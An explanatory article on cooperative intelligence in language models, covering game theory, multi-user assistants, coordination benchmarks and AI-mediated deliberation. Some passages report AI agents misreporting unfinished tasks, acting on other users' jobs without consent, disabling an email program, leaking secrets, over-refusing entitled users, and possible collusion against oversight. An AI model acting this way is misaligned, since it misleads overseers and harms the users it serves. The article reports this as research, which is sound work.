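# How well large language models cooperate, and how their cooperative intelligence can be measured

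## What is cooperative intelligence?

Cooperative intelligence is the ability to find and secure mutual gains across a wide range of situations and partners. A mutual gain is a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off; economists call it a Pareto improvement. People, firms and governments have this ability in different degrees. Since about 2020, a small research field called cooperative AI has studied it in machines. It has become a practical concern with large language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, because people have begun to let them write messages, make bookings and negotiate on their users' behalf. A model set up to take actions over many steps, with tools or messages, is called an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

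### One assistant for each person

Suppose four friends want to have dinner on Friday, and each asks an assistant to arrange it. Each friend has a preferred hour, a preferred part of town and a budget. An assistant that serves one friend well will press for that friend's hour, keep quiet about other hours that would also work, and reserve a table early in case the good places fill up. Four assistants working this way can exchange many messages without agreeing, or settle on a plan that all four friends like less than one nobody proposed. No assistant has made a mistake if we judge each by how well it serves its own user. For the group to do better, someone has to find out which hours overlap, and each assistant has to give up a little advantage on the understanding that the others will do the same.

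The problem can also affect people outside the party. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if every diner's assistant did it, nobody could get a table.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure that can arise when several principals each send an agent to act for them. Control fails when an agent does not act as its principal wants, while cooperation fails when the agents work badly together, even if each does what its principal wants. Either failure can come from mismatched aims or a lack of skill. A self-driving car may take the motorway although its passenger prefers the beachfront road,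 or it may miscalculate which route is faster. Two such cars may jam the same road because they cannot plan together, or because both seek an empty motorway that only one can have. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, most AI safety research deals with single systems, and so mostly with control.

### Coordination, mixed motives and social dilemmas

How hard it is to cooperate depends first on how far the parties' interests agree. They agree completely in a pure coordination problem, where every party ranks the possible outcomes in the same order. Two members of a relay team, for example, win or lose together. Wanting the same thing is not enough, because two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed interests.

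Parties with a common interest can still fail, because several solutions may be equally good and they may pick different ones. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, for example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. One copy was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but the failures had little to do with skill. Two much stronger drivers who followed these different rules, with no chance to compare them first, would also block the road.

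Pure conflict is at the opposite end. In chess, for example, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. Everything in between is a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, works through a standard example in which two friends choose a concert. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than apart. Each gets 2 points for going together to their favourite concert, 1 for going together to the other, and 0 for going alone.

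Mixed motives are the normal case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers games in which two players each choose between two actions. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet AI's most celebrated successes in games, in chess, go and two-player poker, all came from pure conflict. Researchers had good reason to start with such games, which are unusually tractable mathematically, but a machine cannot learn to cooperate from them.

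A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Game theorists call the selfish choice defection. The restaurant bookings are a social dilemma, and so is overfishing.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players meet once, choose at the same time and cannot make binding commitments beforehand. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the following payoffs. Each cell gives the row player's points first and the column player's second.

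| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting, whatever Column does. An action that gives a player a strictly higher payoff whatever the others choose is called strictly dominant. Because the game is symmetric, defection is strictly dominant for Column too.

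Two players who follow this reasoning end up at 1, 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium in this game, because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and the exploited player in the other two cells can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Both players can see that mutual cooperation would give them 2 each instead of 1, but neither can bring it about alone.

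Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, each scores 1 point more than if neither did.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss from failing to cooperate can be nearly total even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and makes the best choice available to it. They measure the loss as a fraction of the gap between the players' average best payoff and their average worst. Here that gap is 3, and mutual defection forgoes 1 point per player, or a third of it. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises to 100 and the reward for lone defection to 101, with the other payoffs unchanged, defection still dominates. Each player then forgoes 99 points out of a gap of 101, and making the agents more obedient to their principals would not recover any of them.

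Some decision theorists deny that defection is the only rational choice. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that a player who faces a sufficiently similar opponent should expect both to choose alike. The only possible payoffs are then 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so cooperating is better. Theorists disagree about whether a player may treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, or should count only what the choice causes. The argument is rarely strong for people, who are seldom that similar, but it is stronger for AI agents, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, because two of them may well run on the same model.

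### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into four kinds: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. Each can help where the earlier ones are not enough.

Understanding means taking into account what others will do, and what they believe and want. For example, suppose two researchers must each choose a problem to work on. Both want to collaborate, but the first is happy with either problem, while the second prefers one of them. If the first researcher doesn't know about this preference, they may choose different problems, which would leave both worse off. Knowing the preference is enough for the first researcher to prevent this.

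Often nobody can infer the missing fact, so someone has to share it. Two people who enjoy each other's company do better to compare calendars than to guess when the other is free. Sharing information works smoothly when interests coincide, but when they conflict, each side has a reason to misrepresent what it knows, like the assistant that hides its user's free hours, and the listener has a reason to doubt what it hears.

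Understanding and communication don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players already understand the game and a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs. The players lack commitment, the ability to make a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. Drivers can face a similar problem. A driver may be willing to make room for a car that needs to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not stay in front. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so Column cooperates. The commitment has to be conditional, because if Row bound itself to cooperate regardless, Column would defect and get 3.

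Commitments of that kind usually need outside support from institutions, which for Dafoe and colleagues include conventions and informal norms as well as laws and formal bodies. For instance, members of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing files to anyone who shares none, and later the software can enforce the same rule by slowing the service for free-riders. The rule changes the game the members play. The political scientist James Fearon has conjectured that designing such changes is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

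### From many environments to many partners

An ability can be defined by the skills it consists of or by the results it produces. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the second approach. They compared ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and extracted a common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately left skills such as planning and reasoning out of the definition. These skills matter because they help an agent succeed, and a machine might succeed by means that people do not have.

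When other agents are present, the definition must also specify who they are. The same agent will do well among allies and badly among enemies, so its score means little without that information. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) makes this point and defines cooperative social intelligence as the capability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards. This definition covers pure coordination but leaves out situations with mixed motives, where most of the difficulty lies.

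*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends Legg and Hutter's account from many environments to many co-players, and counts only goals that represent mutual gains. An agent is cooperatively intelligent to the extent that it can achieve mutual gains in a wide range of situations and with a wide range of partners. This excludes a skilled extortionist, who achieves goals with all sorts of people but without mutual gains. It also excludes two partners who have practised together and coordinate well only with each other. The paper builds a formal test on this idea, in a simulated world where language models talk and act.

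This is not the only definition. In the introductory post *Cooperative AI*, a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff prefers a definition in which the agent achieves its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An outcome can satisfy one definition but not the other. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each value the motorway at 6 points and the beachfront road at 2, and congestion takes 2 or 3 points from a car if both take the same road. Both cars take the motorway, for a joint total of at most 7 points. Sending one to the beachfront would raise the total to 8, which improves social welfare if it is measured as a sum. But the car that moved would drop from at least 3 points to 2, so the change would not be a mutual gain unless the other car compensated it.

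The mutual-gains definition is easier to test because the tester doesn't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But it doesn't address how the parties divide what they gain. If two people always go to the Bach concert that one of them prefers, both are still better off than if they had spent the evening alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, writes that the skills involved have not yet been fully defined.

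### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Cooperative capability is what a model can do to bring about cooperation when it tries, and cooperative propensity is what it tends to do when it has the option to cooperate. The foundation makes this distinction throughout its calls for research. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives vengefulness, spite, a desire for influence over other agents and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples of propensities. Some of these can either help or harm cooperation, as when a readiness to punish deters cheating within a group or starts a cycle of retaliation.

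A model can have the capability to cooperate without the disposition, or vice versa. One model might be able to draft a contract that solves a dilemma, yet defect whenever no contract is available. Another might cooperate every time but be unable to spot a bargain that takes three steps to reach. So a single move in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence. Defection shows a tendency, at least under that prompt, and perhaps some grasp of the payoffs, but almost nothing about whether the model could have got both players out of the dilemma, given the means. Sourbut and colleagues even treat defection as the only thing to do in a true one-shot dilemma. In their view, agents with better cooperative capabilities would have avoided facing one.

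Several virtues of assistants, including obedience, can be mistaken for cooperation. Obedience concerns the relation between an agent and its own principal. Dafoe and colleagues call this vertical coordination and contrast it with horizontal coordination, which involves several principals whose preferences all count. A perfectly obedient assistant would reserve every table in town if told to, even though this would leave none for anyone else.

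An agent that always cooperates also fails, because it gets 0 against a defector every time and teaches the defector that defecting works. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, and doubts that many people would deploy an agent so easy to exploit. In a teaching unit, the foundation gives students a choice between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that protects its user's interests. Most people and companies would probably choose the second. If so, few will use cooperative agents unless those agents also benefit their own principals. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat shows how this can work when the same players meet repeatedly. It cooperates first, answers defection with defection, and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does.

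Agreeableness can make coordination fail, as the example of the two concert-goers shows. If each defers to the other's taste out of courtesy, the Bach lover goes to the Stravinsky concert, the Stravinsky lover goes to the Bach concert, and both get 0.

### When cooperation harms others

A gain is mutual only among a particular set of parties, and it may harm people outside that set. Bidders who collude in an auction cooperate at the seller's expense, and firms that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense. Students who share answers in an exam are also cooperating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and warns that it could make safety schemes that set one AI system against another fail.

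Cooperative skills can also be misused. An agent that understands what others want can manipulate them, and the methods that make a promise credible can also make a threat credible. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, another of the foundation's calls, therefore asks for measures that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to do more good than harm. Their first argument is that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Their second is that gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when all sides make them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. They also argue that, historically,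 larger cooperative structures seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones. These arguments make the hypothesis plausible but fall well short of proving it, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. The second argument also depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, because coercive gains do not cancel out when one party to a negotiation has a strong agent and the other has a weak one or none.

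## Do today's assistants serve one person or a group?

In the dinner example, each friend had their own assistant. Developers mostly build assistants to serve one person, and the clearest evidence is how they train and test them. Usage data seem to support this but cannot prove it. Some products, though, already put one assistant in a group of people.

### Training

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers first train it on example conversations and then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that both steps assume a single user. The usual conversation format has labels for the user's and the assistant's messages, but none for a second user's. If Ana and Ben both write, the software typically puts their messages into one user turn, with their names as ordinary text. The rating step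 usually reduces people's preferences to one number per answer, which cannot record that an answer was good for Ana and bad for Ben.

Having no separate label for each speaker doesn't prevent a model from serving two people, since it can still read their names. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who said what, and models protected restricted information about equally well with each. The missing label may therefore matter less than models' lack of practice with people who want different things.

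### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans and used a model to sort one message from each into 24 categories. Practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of use. The same three uses still led in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026), published when ChatGPT had more than a billion users. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index classified what Claude produced in each conversation. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

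These look like things that one person asks for and uses alone. But none of the 24 categories is for arranging something with other people, so group use could be common and still not show up. An itinerary for four friends would probably count as practical guidance. Email drafts, which are 7% of what Claude produces in work conversations, are always written to someone else. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only plans that individuals generally manage. It excludes enterprise accounts, where shared use is perhaps most likely.

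*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and provides direct evidence that assistants built for one user end up involving other people. Families and groups of friends share an assistant that keeps one set of memories and permissions, and an assistant in a shared room may mistake a bystander's words for its user's. The review included only studies that documented or argued for some risk, so it shows how such cases go wrong but not how common they are.

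### What leaderboards test

In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests for models) on public leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum for any that concerned multi-agent settings. They found two: Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a group of knowledge tests on finance. Even two may be an overcount, because the finance tests measure knowledge rather than how a model deals with another party.

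The count includes only tests that leaderboards track. Researchers have built others, including several for assistants serving groups of users that appeared in 2026 alone. But a developer who wants to advertise a new model has little reason to improve a skill that leaderboards don't measure.

### Assistants in group chats

Some assistant products already serve groups as well as individuals. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, studied a Chinese chat application whose assistant takes part in group conversations. They built a benchmark from 50 real groups and 80,299 messages about trips, classes, hobbies and shared projects.

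In one group chat, nine people agree to leave on 1 May, later switch to 30 April, and ask the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reply uses the new date and counts all nine travellers. Hu and colleagues scored replies out of 1 against a list of such points, subtracting marks for errors. GPT-5.6-terra, which received the whole chat history, averaged 0.51 when a request depended on one earlier fact, 0.44 when it depended on several, and 0.30 when a newer statement had replaced an older one. No system scored above 0.38 on this last kind of request. The automated judge tended to be too strict, so the decline across the three kinds of request is more informative than the scores themselves.

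These conflicts are fairly mild, because the group has already settled which statement holds. The assistant has to notice the change, but it doesn't have to choose between two members who still disagree.

### Whose instructions count?

Yang and colleagues gave 26 models unresolved conflicts between users, with the rule that the assistant should follow the person with more authority and still carry out any requests that don't conflict. In one case, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development, while an engineer asks the assistant to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The best models were good at choosing which requests to follow. On a 100-point score that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests, Gemini 3 Pro got 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol got 96.9. They were less reliable at carrying out the requests they had accepted. GPT-5.6-Sol's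 accuracy in carrying out requests was 94.2% when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

Scheduling was harder. The assistant had to find a meeting time by asking each participant, and even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in a fifth of cases. It did worse when participants revealed only part of their availability. Some weaker models chose a time before asking everyone.

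High scores on the first test show that a model can apply a ranking of people. That is closer to obedience than to cooperation, and it does not help four friends of equal standing. Yang and colleagues tested compliance with stated rules and left how to weigh different people's preferences to future work. They also warn that ranking people by seniority alone could entrench existing power, and say users should be able to contest an assistant's decision. There is separate evidence, from mediation, on whether models can help equals agree.

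In real use, the assistant may fail to identify who holds authority. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, accounts on the chat platform Discord, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who controlled its set-up, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

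Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or were vulnerable to people impersonating their owner. One agent tried to keep a secret it had received by email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. But agents also refused to help forge an email and resisted some attempts at manipulation.

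The eleven failures show that capable models can fail in these ways in a realistic set-up, but they are little evidence of how often this happens, because people were actively trying to cause them. One problem they point to is that a display name on a chat platform doesn't prove who is writing, which better judgment alone may not solve. *MSI-Bench* (2026) includes a related test for voice assistants, in which one speaker asks for an action that only another speaker can authorise. The second speaker has either approved the action, rejected it or not yet decided.

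### Keeping secrets from some members

An assistant that speaks in a group must also judge what each listener is allowed to know. With 5 private facts and 12 listeners, that makes 60 judgments, and stating a fact leaks it if even one listener shouldn't know it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tests this in simulated workplace chats, where the model speaks for one employee and has notes that mix private facts with useful ones. For instance, if the notes include the employee's chronic illness and need to avoid extra work, the model should turn down extra work without mentioning the illness.

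Ruzzetti and colleagues compared group chats with private chats in which the model had the same notes but only one recipient. In both, they told the model who should not learn the sensitive facts. GPT-5.5 leaked them in 14% of private replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%, so a privacy test with only one recipient would have missed much of the leakage. Five small open models leaked far more often, in 57% to 70% of group replies, though one of them leaked slightly less in groups than in private.

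An assistant that refuses to share anything protects privacy but fails users who are entitled to the information. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, the assistant guarded confidential records that only some users could see. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the records. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and its privacy score fell from an initial 99.7 over ten rounds of requests. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can do well on both.

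An agent's silence can also shift burdens onto other people. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents each manage one person's calendar and must schedule five meetings, with three people at each. Moving an existing appointment carries a penalty that only that person's agent can see. When these penalties varied, teams scheduled between 77% and 84% of the meetings that each model had to attend. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its user's calendar, but it incurred the highest avoidable penalty and shared the burden least evenly. If an agent doesn't say which appointments carry a high penalty, the others have no reason to schedule around them. The pattern is weak, however, because Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the lowest avoidable penalty, although that figure counts only the meetings that took place.

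### One agent each, or one for everybody?

*CalBench* comes close to the dinner problem, but it doesn't show whether the friends would do better with a single shared assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this by comparing three arrangements. In the first, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In the second, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The third was the same as the second but without messages. The users had no common goal, but they all drew on one scarce resource. The experiments covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 episodes (complete runs) of each scenario in each arrangement.

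In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget for one night. In one scenario, their jobs need 288 million tokens (units of text), but the budget is 100 million. One researcher, Nadia, has jobs that supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa's jobs can wait until Friday. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best achievable value. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30%, and a single Opus 5 coordinator scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 teams scored 12%, and a single Sonnet 5 coordinator scored 32%. When team members could not communicate, the Opus 5 teams scored 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams 2%.

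The second environment is a queue of software changes. Four programmers each want a fix included before a release, but the shared testing machines cannot check them all in time. The gap between teams and coordinators was smaller here. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%.

In the third, urgent patients contact a clinic with no free appointments. Success means that the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the routine patient who loses theirs gets another. Each team has 17 to 52 agents. A patient may give all the relevant facts in one call or spread them over two to five.

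| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Several calls: team | Several calls: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people. One user makes a request, such as an early dinner to fit a medication schedule, and the test is whether the final booking meets it. Coordinators met it about twice as often as teams did.

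### Why the teams did worse

In the computing environment, many agents did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished, which was associated with lower scores. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, which makes the group's score hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation.

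In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late. Across the four models tested, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in a booking, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them. Agents that had the request in view honoured it far more often than those that didn't, though not always. In most team episodes, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

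Clinic agents sometimes failed to use information they had. For 57% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams missed when facts came over several calls, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact when it took its last action. It tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Across both kinds of call, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because the clinic's shared notes already contained much of the information.

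The gap is not purely a failure to cooperate, because the comparison changes the agents' information and instructions as well as their number. A coordinator starts with everyone's requests, and in the computing scenario its instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Each team agent started with only what its own user had told it, though this is a fair reflection of how people delegate. The scores in the first two environments are also weighted totals, and the researchers chose the weights. A higher total is not always a mutual gain, since the best plan may give Rosa nothing that night.

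### What helped

No single remedy worked everywhere. In the computing environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which raised scores at every team size. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but the coordinator had no such instruction, so the advantage may come from the instruction rather than the arrangement. In the software queue, agents reached 97% of the best value when they knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead cut the last item at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well knowing only the order of priority.

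Clinic teams did better when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of coordinators without these instructions. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from how each agent treated its own patient.

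Paliskara and colleagues reran group-booking episodes in which Claude teams had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns and Sonnet 5 teams in 30.3%. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. But a check in the ordering system that blocked the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages raised the figures to 73.1% and 62.3%. The check has to be part of the shared platform, so one user with a better assistant could not have supplied it.

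## Can language models help people reach agreement?

When the people in a group have equal standing, an assistant can't defer to whoever is in charge, so it has to look for something they would all accept. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

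### How the Habermas Machine works

The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes privately writing a short opinion. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. This rule always picks a draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one, and it prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

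The system repeats this simulated election to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule selects the group's statement. Each member then criticises the statement in private, and the system drafts revised statements in the same way. Finally, the members vote again and say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

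*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that the simulated election contributed most to members' approval. The machine's success therefore seems to come more from predicting what each person would accept than from writing well.

### How it compared with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as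 summaries. The machine's advantage over these amateurs was modest, and professional mediators might do better.

The round of criticism also helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but one version of the machine never received them. Members still ranked statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms.

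Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from anything specific to AI.

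### What happens to the minority

A mediator could raise approval by writing down the majority's view. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. However, members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so a minority can gain influence over the text while losing supporters.

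These weights are also averages, so they don't guarantee anything to a particular minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the drafting model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and a statement that insults a minority 1% of the time. If 60% of the group slightly prefer the insulting statement, the method selects it.

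They propose a different test, the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. Smaller coalitions need a larger share. A coalition of 40%, for instance, must prefer more than 60% of the alternatives. In the example, the insulted 40% prefer 99% of the alternatives, so they can block the insult. The excess over the 60% threshold, 39 percentage points, measures how far the statement is from common ground. The excess is zero for the neutral summaries.

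In simulations with preferences written by ChatGPT, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could pick statements that did badly on this measure. Designers could fix this by changing only the voting rule, which is a separate part of the machine. But the guarantee depends on which pool of possible statements is used as the starting point, and someone has to choose a pool that everybody accepts.

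### Is agreement the right goal?

A statement can win wide agreement by saying very little. Almost any group would endorse a statement that children deserve good schools, but this would not help it choose between two school budgets. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine built to maximise endorsement might produce such bland statements for large groups, although the small groups in their experiments got informative ones. For 1,000 people, they suggest a method they had not yet tested, which is to find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can inspect the result at every level. Participants would still have to read and write a lot, which is why *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

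The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so it may give a misinformed group a false statement that everyone approves of.

Some political theorists object to making agreement the goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private, when deliberation should involve citizens reasoning together in public. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that even Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus.

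Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement, and that it is only a proposal, which people can reject. This answers the complaint about forced consensus fairly well, but not the one about privacy. The researchers also accept that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that conversation can build.

### Does the machine steer opinion?

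The most worrying evidence comes from the 2024 study's virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Deliberation may have brought out arguments that most people find convincing, or the machine may have pushed every group the same way.

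Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups whose statements leaned further to one side also moved further to that side, and found no significant relationship. This is evidence against the simplest kind of bias. But the test compares groups with each other, so it could miss an influence that affected all of them equally.

Another possibility is that participants trust the system because they think it is more objective than it is, and that this trust itself changes the outcome. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this in a letter to *Science* in May 2025, as summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their minds, but people who were steered without noticing would not have reported it.

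The participants also had little reason to manipulate the machine, because the result had no consequences. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still listed as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. For example, someone who learned how the machine works might exaggerate their opinion to move the statement closer to their view.

### Facilitating a live discussion

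Other researchers have put models into conversations between people, where a facilitator must also follow the discussion and decide when to speak. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities. The groups' decisions determined how the researchers spent $7,200 of real money, and groups that agreed more had more influence. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it had little room to do so, because the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after talking for five minutes.

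Facilitation did appear to change how groups divided the money. They gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitator, and 3.8 points less with another, than without a facilitator. A test that measured only agreement would have missed this shift. The transcripts suggest that it happened because the model repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them more prominent. A human who summarised the discussion might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one. This analysis was exploratory, and the models were small ones from 2025.

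Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive. Yet they took turns no more equally than before, and the participants in each group sent slightly fewer messages. Counting turns is a crude test of inclusion, since a person can be heard better without speaking more often. Still, the result shows that people's satisfaction is weak evidence that a facilitator has balanced the discussion.

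### When there is a right answer

Charity budgets have no correct answer, so they can't be used to test whether a facilitator helps people agree on the truth. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task that has one. Three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. All three saw some of the same facts, but each also had facts the others lacked, and each person's own information pointed to a different candidate. They had to pool what they knew to identify the best one.

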